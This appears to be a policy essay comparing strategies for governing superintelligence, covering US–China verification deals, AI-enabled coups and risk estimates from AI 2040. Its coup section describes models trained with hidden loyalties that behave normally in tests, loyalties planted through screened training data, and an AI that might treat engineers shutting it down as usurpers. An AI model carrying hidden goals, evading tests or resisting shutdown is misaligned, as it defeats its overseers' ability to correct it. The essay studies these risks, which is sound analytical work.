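The gap between American and Chinese models is fairly small. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. In August, Lifland's group had estimated the gap at four to eight months. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be larger.

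The gap in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

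Larsen's estimate of how compute affects the speed of an intelligence explosion implies that a country with a seventh of America's compute would progress about four and a half times more slowly once AI does the research. At that rate, China would make less than three months' worth of American progress in a year, unless it copied or stole the results. Chinese leaders who believed this would have good reason to accept a deal that stopped both countries and let Chinese companies catch up.

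*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and argues that a rising and confident power would probably not accept extremely invasive inspections because of an American lead in AI of perhaps eight months. Kyle Chan's testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for general intelligence is another reason for doubt.

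Kokotajlo replies to this critic that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If China catches up, its interest in a deal weakens but America's grows. That is reasonable, but there may be no time when both want the same deal. Friedman argues that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions America would find hardest to make.

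### What governments said in November

China's government and Communist Party sounded more alarmed about AI in November 2026. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

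This is some evidence against the view that Beijing doesn't take the danger seriously, but an essay in a Party journal is much less than an offer to admit American inspectors. China can also act on the fear at home without a deal. A Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls for laws, monitoring and emergency plans so that AI "always remains under human control", and one government can do all of that alone.

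The White House has told frontier companies to hire outside safety auditors, but its published plan is still to win the race. The House Select Committee on competition with China complained in 2026 that the United States had not made full use of China's dependence on foreign chips and equipment. Tighter export controls might make China more willing to make a deal by leaving it further behind, but they might also convince it that the United States would never accept parity.

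On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot make either country take part.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts would be useful practice for a stricter agreement, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign.

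### How long earlier agreements lasted

The best precedent for a lasting deal is a pair of treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow signed START in 1991, and New START replaced it in 2011. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and both regularly exchanged data on their missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

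Two decades or more would be enough for Plan A. But nuclear treaties could survive a little cheating. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so an extra 50 would hardly have changed the balance of power. A secret AI project that began an intelligence explosion might change it completely, so each government would have to worry about much smaller violations.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 failed much sooner, and better monitoring could not have prevented that. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left in 2018 after a new president decided the terms were bad. Leaving was easier because President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. A US–China deal on AI made quickly by a president alone would have the same weakness, and Senate approval might take longer than a fast takeoff would allow.

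Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself gives Plan A's agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6% a year, or 28% over the first five years, somewhat lower than Lifland's estimate of 35% to 40%.

### When the evidence is clear and nobody acts

Inspectors can only report what they find. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and Anthropic has suggested such agreements as a loose model for AI. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia denied it, and the two countries argued for five years until the United States withdrew in 2019. If algorithms improve twofold each year, a secret project with 500,000 chips would need only slightly more than five years to catch up with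 the companies of 2029.

The AI Futures Project imagines similar failures for its own plan. In several of them the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, officials approve an AI because they want it to succeed, or a leader decides to race and dares everyone else to stop him. The threat to destroy a cheater's data centres is meant to deter deliberate violations. It is much less useful against an official who honestly persuades himself that an odd reading is an accounting error.

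A dangerous AI project may also give no unmistakable sign. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other would see it, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinions of a panel of experts who disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this makes the threat of destruction less believable as a response to dangerous AI and more likely to serve some other purpose. China, for example, might destroy both countries' data centres if it thought its own economy needed them less than its rival's did.

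The same critic complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other by telephone until they agree to a ban. A real government would want to know in advance who decides such cases, especially if the alternative were the destruction of its data centres. But the two governments would probably not accept the same tiebreaker. Kokotajlo replies that his team considered adding more structure and decided against it. He says he would welcome a better design, and that even this kind of bargaining would improve on the present situation.

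Friedman would build up to a deal gradually. The two countries could start by notifying each other about large data centres, allowing limited visits to civilian ones and setting up crisis hotlines. They could add stricter obligations later, with outside arbitration and a notice period for withdrawal. Each country could see whether the other kept its word at each step, before much depended on it. This approach makes sense with a decade to spare, so it suits the slower forecasts much better than the faster ones.

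Kokotajlo expects something more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact who settle problems as they come up. The two countries had been hostile, and the Soviets spied on the atomic bomb project throughout the alliance, yet they cooperated closely because they feared Germany more than each other. The alliance lasted about four years and fell apart soon after Germany was defeated. It is therefore an encouraging precedent for starting a slowdown quickly, but not for sustaining one until 2040.

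## Whether preventing AI takeover makes human takeover likelier

A lasting deal would give researchers time to solve alignment, but an aligned AI would still follow its operators' orders, and it would work equally hard whether they wanted to cure diseases or rule a country.

### How obedient AI removes a check on rulers

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even after a successful coup, a dictator needs officials to collect taxes and workers to produce what is taxed. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs, a ruler would no longer need people's cooperation.

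In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power.

An AI could be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army replaces most of its soldiers with robots that obey a chain of command headed by the president. If the president ordered them to surround the legislature, they would do it without anyone having to tamper with them.

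A chief executive or a few engineers might also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to serve them while behaving normally in tests. Automated research would make this easier, because fewer employees would see how the company builds its models, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. The government might then use the model throughout the state, believing it to be neutral. Someone might be able to plant a loyalty with training data that passes a safety screen, as Claude planted misalignment in Anthropic's October experiment.

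The third route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. During an intelligence explosion, the head of a project could direct millions of copies of an AI to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons before anyone outside the project had a comparable system.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each. Developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, even if the order came from the head of state or the company's chief executive. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties. Companies would tell outsiders what their best systems can do and share access to those systems. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers so that no one person could control all of it.

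Training AI to refuse is the easiest of these measures, but a developer can undo it with further training. A customer can also switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused some uses of Claude. The law may also be unclear, for instance if a president declares an emergency and the courts have not yet ruled on it.

An AI that sometimes refuses its operators is also slightly harder to control. A system trained to resist usurpers might decide that the engineers trying to shut it down were usurpers. Developers could reduce this risk by allowing the AI to decline orders but not to deceive people or fight back.

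### Measures that reduce both dangers

Preventing AI takeover conflicts only partly with preventing human takeover. A model with a hidden loyalty to its maker and a model with a hidden goal of its own both behave well until they have a chance to act otherwise, so a test that exposes one would probably expose the other. Better security also helps prevent both kinds of takeover, since a thief can use a stolen model for a coup or lose control of it.

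A coup attempt could cause a takeover by misaligned AI. The plotters would have to put AI in charge of weapons and remove many of the people who could check on it. If the AI were secretly misaligned, it would then have most of what it needed to seize power.

Efforts to prevent AI takeover and human takeover conflict most over who should build the strongest AI. Many proposals for reducing the risk of misalignment would reduce the number of developers, which leaves fewer people able to stop the remaining developers from seizing power.

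| Who builds the strongest AI | Risk of human takeover | Risk of misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| One merged national project | Highest, because the same government controls the AI and the army | Lower if companies stop racing each other, higher if China speeds up in response |
| One leading company | High, but the government can still step in | Lower only if the company uses its lead to slow down |
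| An international body that can enforce its rules | Lower if several governments must agree to major decisions | Lower if the body can slow development, higher if excluded countries rush |
| Many developers | Lowest, as long as none gets far ahead | Highest without regulation, because they race and each may make a mistake |

### The case for and against one national project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives arguments for and against centralising AI development. If the United States merged its AI companies' projects, the companies would no longer have to race one another. Pooling their chips might also put the country far enough ahead of China to slow down when it mattered. A thief would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government could help to protect them.

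Having fewer projects could also mean fewer chances of disaster. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of building an AI that takes over. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Merging them into one project that is as risky as a single company would reduce this to 5%. Even if the merged project raced harder against China and its risk doubled to 10%, that would still be less than half the risk from five companies.

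But the companies use similar methods, so their risks are probably not independent. If they would all succeed or all fail, the combined risk is only 5%, and a merged project with a 10% risk would be worse.

Forethought expects China to respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American models. A president who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it harder to pause. Competition helps safety in some ways, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Even without a merger, the government could use regulation to limit the worst effects of racing.

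The main objection to a merged project is that it would concentrate power. There would be no American competitor with the expertise to discover a hidden loyalty, and no commercial pressure to sell the best systems to anyone else. Congress could write checks and balances into the project, but Forethought asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them. A company, by contrast, can't get rid of its competitors when they become inconvenient. Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising is probably harmful overall.

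### A company or an alliance in the lead

A company that reached superintelligence well before anyone else might disarm every army and prevent others from catching up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build human-level AI could become the world's government in this way, without anyone planning it. A private company is the least likely kind of project to do so, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force.

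This is only limited reassurance, because the government would then have its own project, set up in haste and without other countries. If the government failed to act in time, a chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several democratic governments, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes such a project in detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. This would give the project a monopoly, which would allow it to slow down during an intelligence explosion.

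The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as limits on whom the AI may be loyal to, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15%, so even if they all voted with the United States, the total would be 67%, just over the two thirds required.

Voting rules would do little to stop a president who is prepared to use force, and half the project's data centres would be in the United States. Forethought would give all the founders' leaders access to kill switches for the data centres, and split the encrypted model weights among the founders so that none held a complete copy. It concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. The proposal's author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because software alone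 now seems less likely to drive a very large intelligence explosion.

Such a project could increase the danger of misaligned takeover elsewhere. China could join and buy a share but would not be a founder. A government that expected its rivals to rule the world might steal their model, take shortcuts on safety or attack. Forethought would therefore offer countries outside the project major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. But nobody could enforce an American promise of this kind against the owner of a superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner's offer to China has the same weakness.

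An international body could oversee AI development without building AI itself. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would have inspectors but no advanced AI of its own. Someone who gained control of the council could hold back rivals, but would still have to develop superintelligence before they could use it to seize power. In this respect, an inspectorate is safer than a joint project to build AI. It would still need safeguards against a government using inspections to favour its own companies.

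### Many developers at the frontier

With several developers at the frontier, a would-be dictator would face opponents with comparable AI. Courts, newspapers and other companies could also buy access to good systems. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is consistent with Forethought's reasoning.

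Having many developers reduces the risk of a coup much more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. In a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion could turn one company's lead of months into a lead of years, and the protection from having many developers could disappear quickly.

Plan A tries to keep many developers while preventing a race between them, by limiting how fast capabilities grow and making research public. If this worked, it would reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human takeover, but it needs regulators that neither the companies nor their governments have captured.

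### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people in order to function, and that this need disappears as AI replaces human work and thought.

A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even owners who would rather employ people face pressure to do the same. The government then collects less tax from workers and more from AI companies, and has more reason to listen to those companies. People can still vote, but they can no longer strike or threaten to take their skills elsewhere. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce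 one another and could become irreversible.

Having many developers offers little protection against this, because competition drives it. Alignment may not prevent it either, because people as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Money would solve only part of the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to live, and recommends making sure their needs are met. Plan A's citizen's dividend would do that, but people who lived on it would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

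*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who could still vote might well interrupt it.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks believers in this outcome have overestimated its speed. He told a Harvard audience in October that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is (quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). This is good evidence that employers adopt AI slowly, but weaker evidence about AI that could run a whole company. Ball accepts that he could be wrong if companies run by AI began to outcompete human ones.

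### The November argument over ceding decisions

Some AI developers expect people to hand over control voluntarily. An employee of a large AI company quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) saw no option for humanity after superintelligence except rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one. He said this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than everyone dying.

Ball calls this expectation the industry's "silent consensus." He says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. He told his Harvard audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

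The argument became a public quarrel a week later. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

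Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei favoured leaving "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI, although he had said on other occasions that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives had already spoken out, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence would leave people "like pet Labradors".

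Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his view, neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Earlier that month, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

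Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thought more automation was often desirable. He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, in which Mills had said that Amodei, as well as his employees, supported handing some decisions to AI. Some of Amodei's past remarks concerned particular tasks, which fits his distinction. But in a 2024 essay he imagined a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources, which is closer to governing.

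The executives disagree less than their quarrel suggests, and their companies' actions are more informative than their slogans. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. Yet Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People still supervise that work, but Amodei did not say how much supervision is needed.

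On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that alignment alone would not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

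Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is hard to apply to the safeguards against a coup. In Plan A's partial handoff, for example, operating nuclear missiles is a task, but an AI that can overrule a president has some power to govern.

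## How the strategies compare in numbers

A strategy can make AI takeover less likely but dictatorship or war more likely, so comparing strategies means weighing several risks. Of the main published comparisons, one rates these risks in words and two estimate their probabilities.

### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team rated four scenarios as low, medium or high risk for each of four kinds of catastrophe.

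| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international "off switch", then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project that races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt does at least as well as every other scenario in every column, so someone who accepts the ratings can prefer it without deciding whether war is worse than dictatorship. Choosing among the other scenarios does require that kind of judgement. For example, light regulation carries less risk of war than the threat of sabotage but more risk of losing control.

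MIRI favours a halt, and the ratings seem to apply to a halt that countries have agreed on and kept. The team lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but the table has no column for the risk that an agreement collapses. It also has no row for a slowdown in which AI keeps improving under inspection, the closest alternative to a halt.

The team has a low opinion of a national project partly because so much would have to go right. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits on hardware or software, keep its AI under control, turn its technical advantage into a decisive one and avoid a power grab at home. If each of these had an independent 80% chance of going well, the chance of all seven going well would be 21%. At 90% each, it would be 48%. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes a similar argument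 about Google's safety plan of April 2025, which depends on at least eight conditions, and favors plans that can succeed in more than one way.

### Two meanings of Plan A

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, ranked plans by how much political will they require and how much time they provide for safety work. He later helped write *AI 2040*.

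In his Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of careful work. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months and then hands the work over to AI quickly, perhaps by "janky" methods. In Plan D, the company's leaders give almost no support, so a small team with limited compute tries to get enough research out of the AI to prepare a plausibly safe handoff. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying, and the main task is to create the political will for something better.

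Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. A much safer plan may deserve less effort if it is very unlikely to happen.

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, uses the same letters as Greenblatt for different strategies. It contrasts its Plan A with four alternatives, which it describes as the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence. Its Plan B is to sabotage China's AI projects, whereas Greenblatt's Plan B doesn't require sabotage, so a risk estimate for "Plan B" is ambiguous unless the source is named. Plan D in *AI 2040* is a race in which companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Its Plan S, the halt, has no counterpart in Greenblatt's list.

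Estimates differ even between the two Plan As. Five of the people who wrote *AI 2040*, including Greenblatt, put the risk of AI takeover under its verified slowdown at between 19% and 30%, so Greenblatt's estimate must be at least 19%, nearly three times his earlier 7%. He may have become more pessimistic, but the plans also differ. His 2025 plan assumes that researchers get their ten years, while a real agreement might be badly run or break down early.

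### Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040*

Eli Lifland made the most detailed comparison in "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*. Hamamoto (2026) reports its main figures in *What Is AI 2040?*. They assume the United States attempts each strategy from early 2029. The first three columns of figures are Lifland's medians across different ways of carrying out a strategy, and the last shows the range of odds that he, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt gave for the strategy happening.

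| Strategy, with its letter in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (A) | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage (B) | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Domestic regulation (C+) | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Spending the lead (C) | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
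| Racing (D) | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Avoiding AI takeover does not guarantee a great future. Under a verified slowdown, roughly 58% of the futures that avoid takeover are great (42 ÷ 72), compared with 40% under racing. The rest of these futures presumably include human takeovers and wars. On these estimates, slowing down also helps with the dangers that remain once AI is under control.

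Extra time explains only part of the differences. Takeoff lasts about five weeks longer if the company spends its lead than if it races, yet Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 40% rather than 25%. Most of that gain must come from how the company uses its time, or from other precautions that a company willing to slow down probably takes.

Lifland also estimated how much safety work each strategy would allow. Racing would allow 200 researcher-years, and a verified slowdown would allow a million. Safety compute grows even more, from the equivalent of 500,000 H100s running for a year to 100 billion. But the estimated risk of takeover falls only from 75% to 28%. Either the extra research has steeply diminishing returns, or much of the remaining risk comes from things that research can't fix, such as a regulator who approves the wrong system.

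The table has no figures for a halt, so readers can't use Lifland's numbers to choose between a halt and Plan A. Hamamoto notes that the Project is sympathetic to a halt and thinks it might be better than Plan A. The numbers also don't cover preparing society, which a government could combine with any of the strategies.

Small changes in definition also affect the estimates. In July, 80,000 Hours reported the Project's odds for Plan A "or something like it" as 5% to 20%, slightly higher than the range in the table. Kokotajlo told the same programme that the chance of total catastrophe was roughly 15% even with Plan A. That is lower than any of the supplement's five estimates of takeover risk, perhaps because he doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

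### What a ten-point change is worth

These figures give a rough idea of how much it would help to make a strategy likelier or safer. The midpoints of the odds are 9% for a verified slowdown, 11.5% for sabotage, 16.5% for domestic regulation, 15% for spending the lead and 37.5% for racing. They add up to 89.5%. The rest covers other outcomes, including a halt, and the calculation leaves it out. The average chance of avoiding takeover, weighted by these odds, is:

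(9 × 72% + 11.5 × 50% + 16.5 × 45% + 15 × 40% + 37.5 × 25%) ÷ 89.5 ≈ 39%

The same calculation gives about a 20% chance of a great future. A 39% chance of avoiding takeover means a 61% chance of takeover. Larsen's own estimate in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* is around 70%.

Now suppose that someone could change one of the inputs by ten percentage points.

| Change | New chance of avoiding AI takeover | Gain, in points |
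|---|---|---|
| Ten points of probability move from racing to a verified slowdown | 44% | 5 |
| Racing becomes ten points safer (35% instead of 25%) | 43% | 4 |
| Ten points of probability move from racing to domestic regulation | 41% | 2 |
| Ten points of probability move from racing to spending the lead | 41% | 2 |

Making a race ten points safer helps almost as much as making a verified slowdown ten points likelier, because a race is much more probable. But the two changes may not be equally hard. The probability of a slowdown would have to more than double, from 9% to 19%. Making a race safer might require only better safety work at a few companies, though they would be doing that work while trying to outrun each other.

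The calculation also treats the strategies as separate, although one can lead to another. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If half of the ten points moved to domestic regulation led to a verified slowdown, the gain would rise from about 2 points to almost 4. So domestic rules are worth considerably more to someone who expects China to respond to them.

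### How disagreement changes the priorities

*AI 2040* makes a joint recommendation, but its writers disagree about the risks. For the scenario's version of spending the lead, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree even more about racing. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover in a race at 10%, and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. Both think a race is fairly likely, at 30% and 28% respectively. Both also put the chance of avoiding takeover under a verified slowdown between 70% and 81%.

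On Kokotajlo's figures, moving ten points of probability from racing to a verified slowdown would gain 6 or 7 points, while making a race ten points safer would gain 3. On Greenblatt's figures, the same shift would gain between 1.5 and 2.6 points, and the safety improvement would gain 2.8. Kokotajlo should therefore put negotiating a deal well ahead of making a race safer. Greenblatt has slightly more reason to work on safety inside the companies, if both changes are equally hard. That fits his 2025 advice to concentrate on Plans C and D.

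Larsen has a different reason to work on making a race safer. He gives racing a 50% chance, the highest of the five, so on his figures, making a race ten percentage points safer would raise overall safety by 5 points.

Their views on racing also affect how much they should fear that a deal will collapse. Davidson notes in *Plan A's Problem with Dry Tinder* that someone who is already very pessimistic about the present course would lose little from the faster race that would follow. Suppose that race would offer half the chance of avoiding takeover that a race today does. Kokotajlo's estimate would fall from 10% to 5% and Greenblatt's from 55% to about 27%, so Greenblatt would have much more to lose from a failed deal.

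*AI 2027*'s happy ending divided its writers in a similar way. Larsen thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the leading company would slow down for a few months, and a 30% chance that such a slowdown would be enough to avoid takeover. Multiplying the two gives a 12% chance of both. In reply, a co-author put the second figure at around 65%, partly by counting cases in which people hardly needed the slowdown. Combined with Larsen's 40%, that would give 26%.

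### How far to trust the figures

These probabilities are judgements by a few people who work together, have played through many of the same scenarios and expect superintelligence fairly soon. If they share a mistaken assumption, averaging their estimates won't remove it. Nobody can test the estimates by trying each strategy many times and counting how often it ends in disaster.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that a verified slowdown is substantially better than sabotage, spending the lead or racing. His colleagues' estimates support this at least for racing. The lowest chance any of them gives a verified slowdown is 70%, and the highest any of them gives racing is 55%, so all five rate the slowdown at least 15 points higher. The order of sabotage and spending the lead is much less certain, because only ten points separate them and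 the group's estimates for spending the lead differ by about 50 points.

People outside the group disagree about more basic questions. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted by Mowshowitz, described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like himself who don't. Someone who gives humanity a 98% chance of avoiding takeover in a race can gain at most 2 percentage points from any other strategy, and could reasonably decide that none is worth its drawbacks. Soares, by contrast, would lower the estimate for the verified slowdown, because he expects people and AIs to reach wrong answers about alignment during the pause.

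The estimates of how likely each strategy is to happen may be the weakest part of the comparison. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that "too many low probability things have to go right". He later decided that this reflected how hard the problem is. Greenblatt has said that Plan A should still work fairly well if it is carried out partially or clumsily, because verification and openness would achieve a lot by themselves (Mowshowitz quotes both men). If he is right, multiplying the chances of each step would make the plan look worse than it is.

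Every estimate also assumes that the strategy begins in early 2029, and in the scenario AI research is not fully automated until 2030. If automation comes before the deal, as the forecasts in the Project's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* suggest, the deal would probably have a worse chance than the table shows.

### What each strategy assumes

Someone who distrusts all these probabilities can still compare the strategies by what has to be true for them to work.

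| Strategy | Length of takeoff | Difficulty of alignment | Checking on rivals | Who needs to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending a lead | The company must recognise the danger before its lead runs out | Solvable in months, with AI's help | No inspections, but the leader must know how far ahead it is | The leading company and its government |
| Domestic pacing | Long enough for the rules to take effect | Solvable with about an extra year, unless a deal follows | Auditors need access to companies at home | Officials who set and enforce the limits |
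| Deterrence or sabotage | Many months, so that a rival can detect a project and respond | Solvable in the time gained, if governments use it for safety | Spies must see enough to know when to act | Leaders who can order attacks |
| Verified slowdown | Late or slow enough for talks and new monitoring equipment | Solvable in about a decade, mostly by expert-level AI | Essential, for research as well as chips | Regulators in both countries |
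| Halt | Late or slow enough for talks | May take decades | Essential, but simpler while training is banned | Governments with wide powers over chips and research |
| Preparing society | Years, for anything that needs new institutions | Easy, or AI stays weak enough to contain | Not needed | No single group, if power stays spread out |

A short takeoff with very hard alignment is the worst case in every row. People could then survive only by delaying the start of automated research or by preparing an agreement in advance.

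### Measures that help under several strategies

A government that can't choose between strategies can begin with measures that several of them need. The broadest example is MIRI's "off switch", which means developing the technical, legal and institutional tools to halt AI development on demand, without deciding beforehand to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that this should appeal even to people who doubt that AI will be misaligned, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and international instability. Someone worried about dictatorship could object that whoever controls the switch could use it selectively.

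Much of the hardware for an off switch would also be useful for a milder policy. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop verification devices, equipment that limits a data centre to running existing models, and auditing tools that protect customers' privacy. A slowdown and a halt would both need these. Regulators could also use them domestically to check that companies keep to their compute limits. The one-page summary for policymakers that the Project added in September includes chip tracking and verification research in its near-term recommendations.

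The summary also recommends more openness from AI companies and more AI experts in government. Both would help officials recognise an intelligence explosion, whatever they then decided to do. Kokotajlo's list also includes protection for whistleblowers, which would matter most where nobody else could see the evidence, for example if a company ignored warnings during a pause or gave its AI a hidden loyalty.

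The usefulness of other measures depends more on the strategy. Better security helps a leading company and makes it harder to cheat on a slowdown, but it weakens deterrence. Export controls could help or hinder a deal with China. Kokotajlo's list mentions "enforcing or repealing" them, while the September summary recommends enforcing the existing ones.

Protection against biological attack helps under every strategy, and Larsen has estimated by how much. He supposed that society became completely immune to biological catastrophe. He guessed that about a quarter of the takeover risk comes from AIs that would strike before they surpassed the top human experts in every field, and that a third of those attempts would use a bioweapon. With a 70% risk of takeover overall, that is:

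¼ × ⅓ × 70% ≈ 6 percentage points

He raised this to about 8 points to account for more advanced AIs that might use the same method. That is more than the gain from moving ten points of probability from racing to a verified slowdown. However, no real programme of masks, air filters and DNA screening would provide complete immunity.

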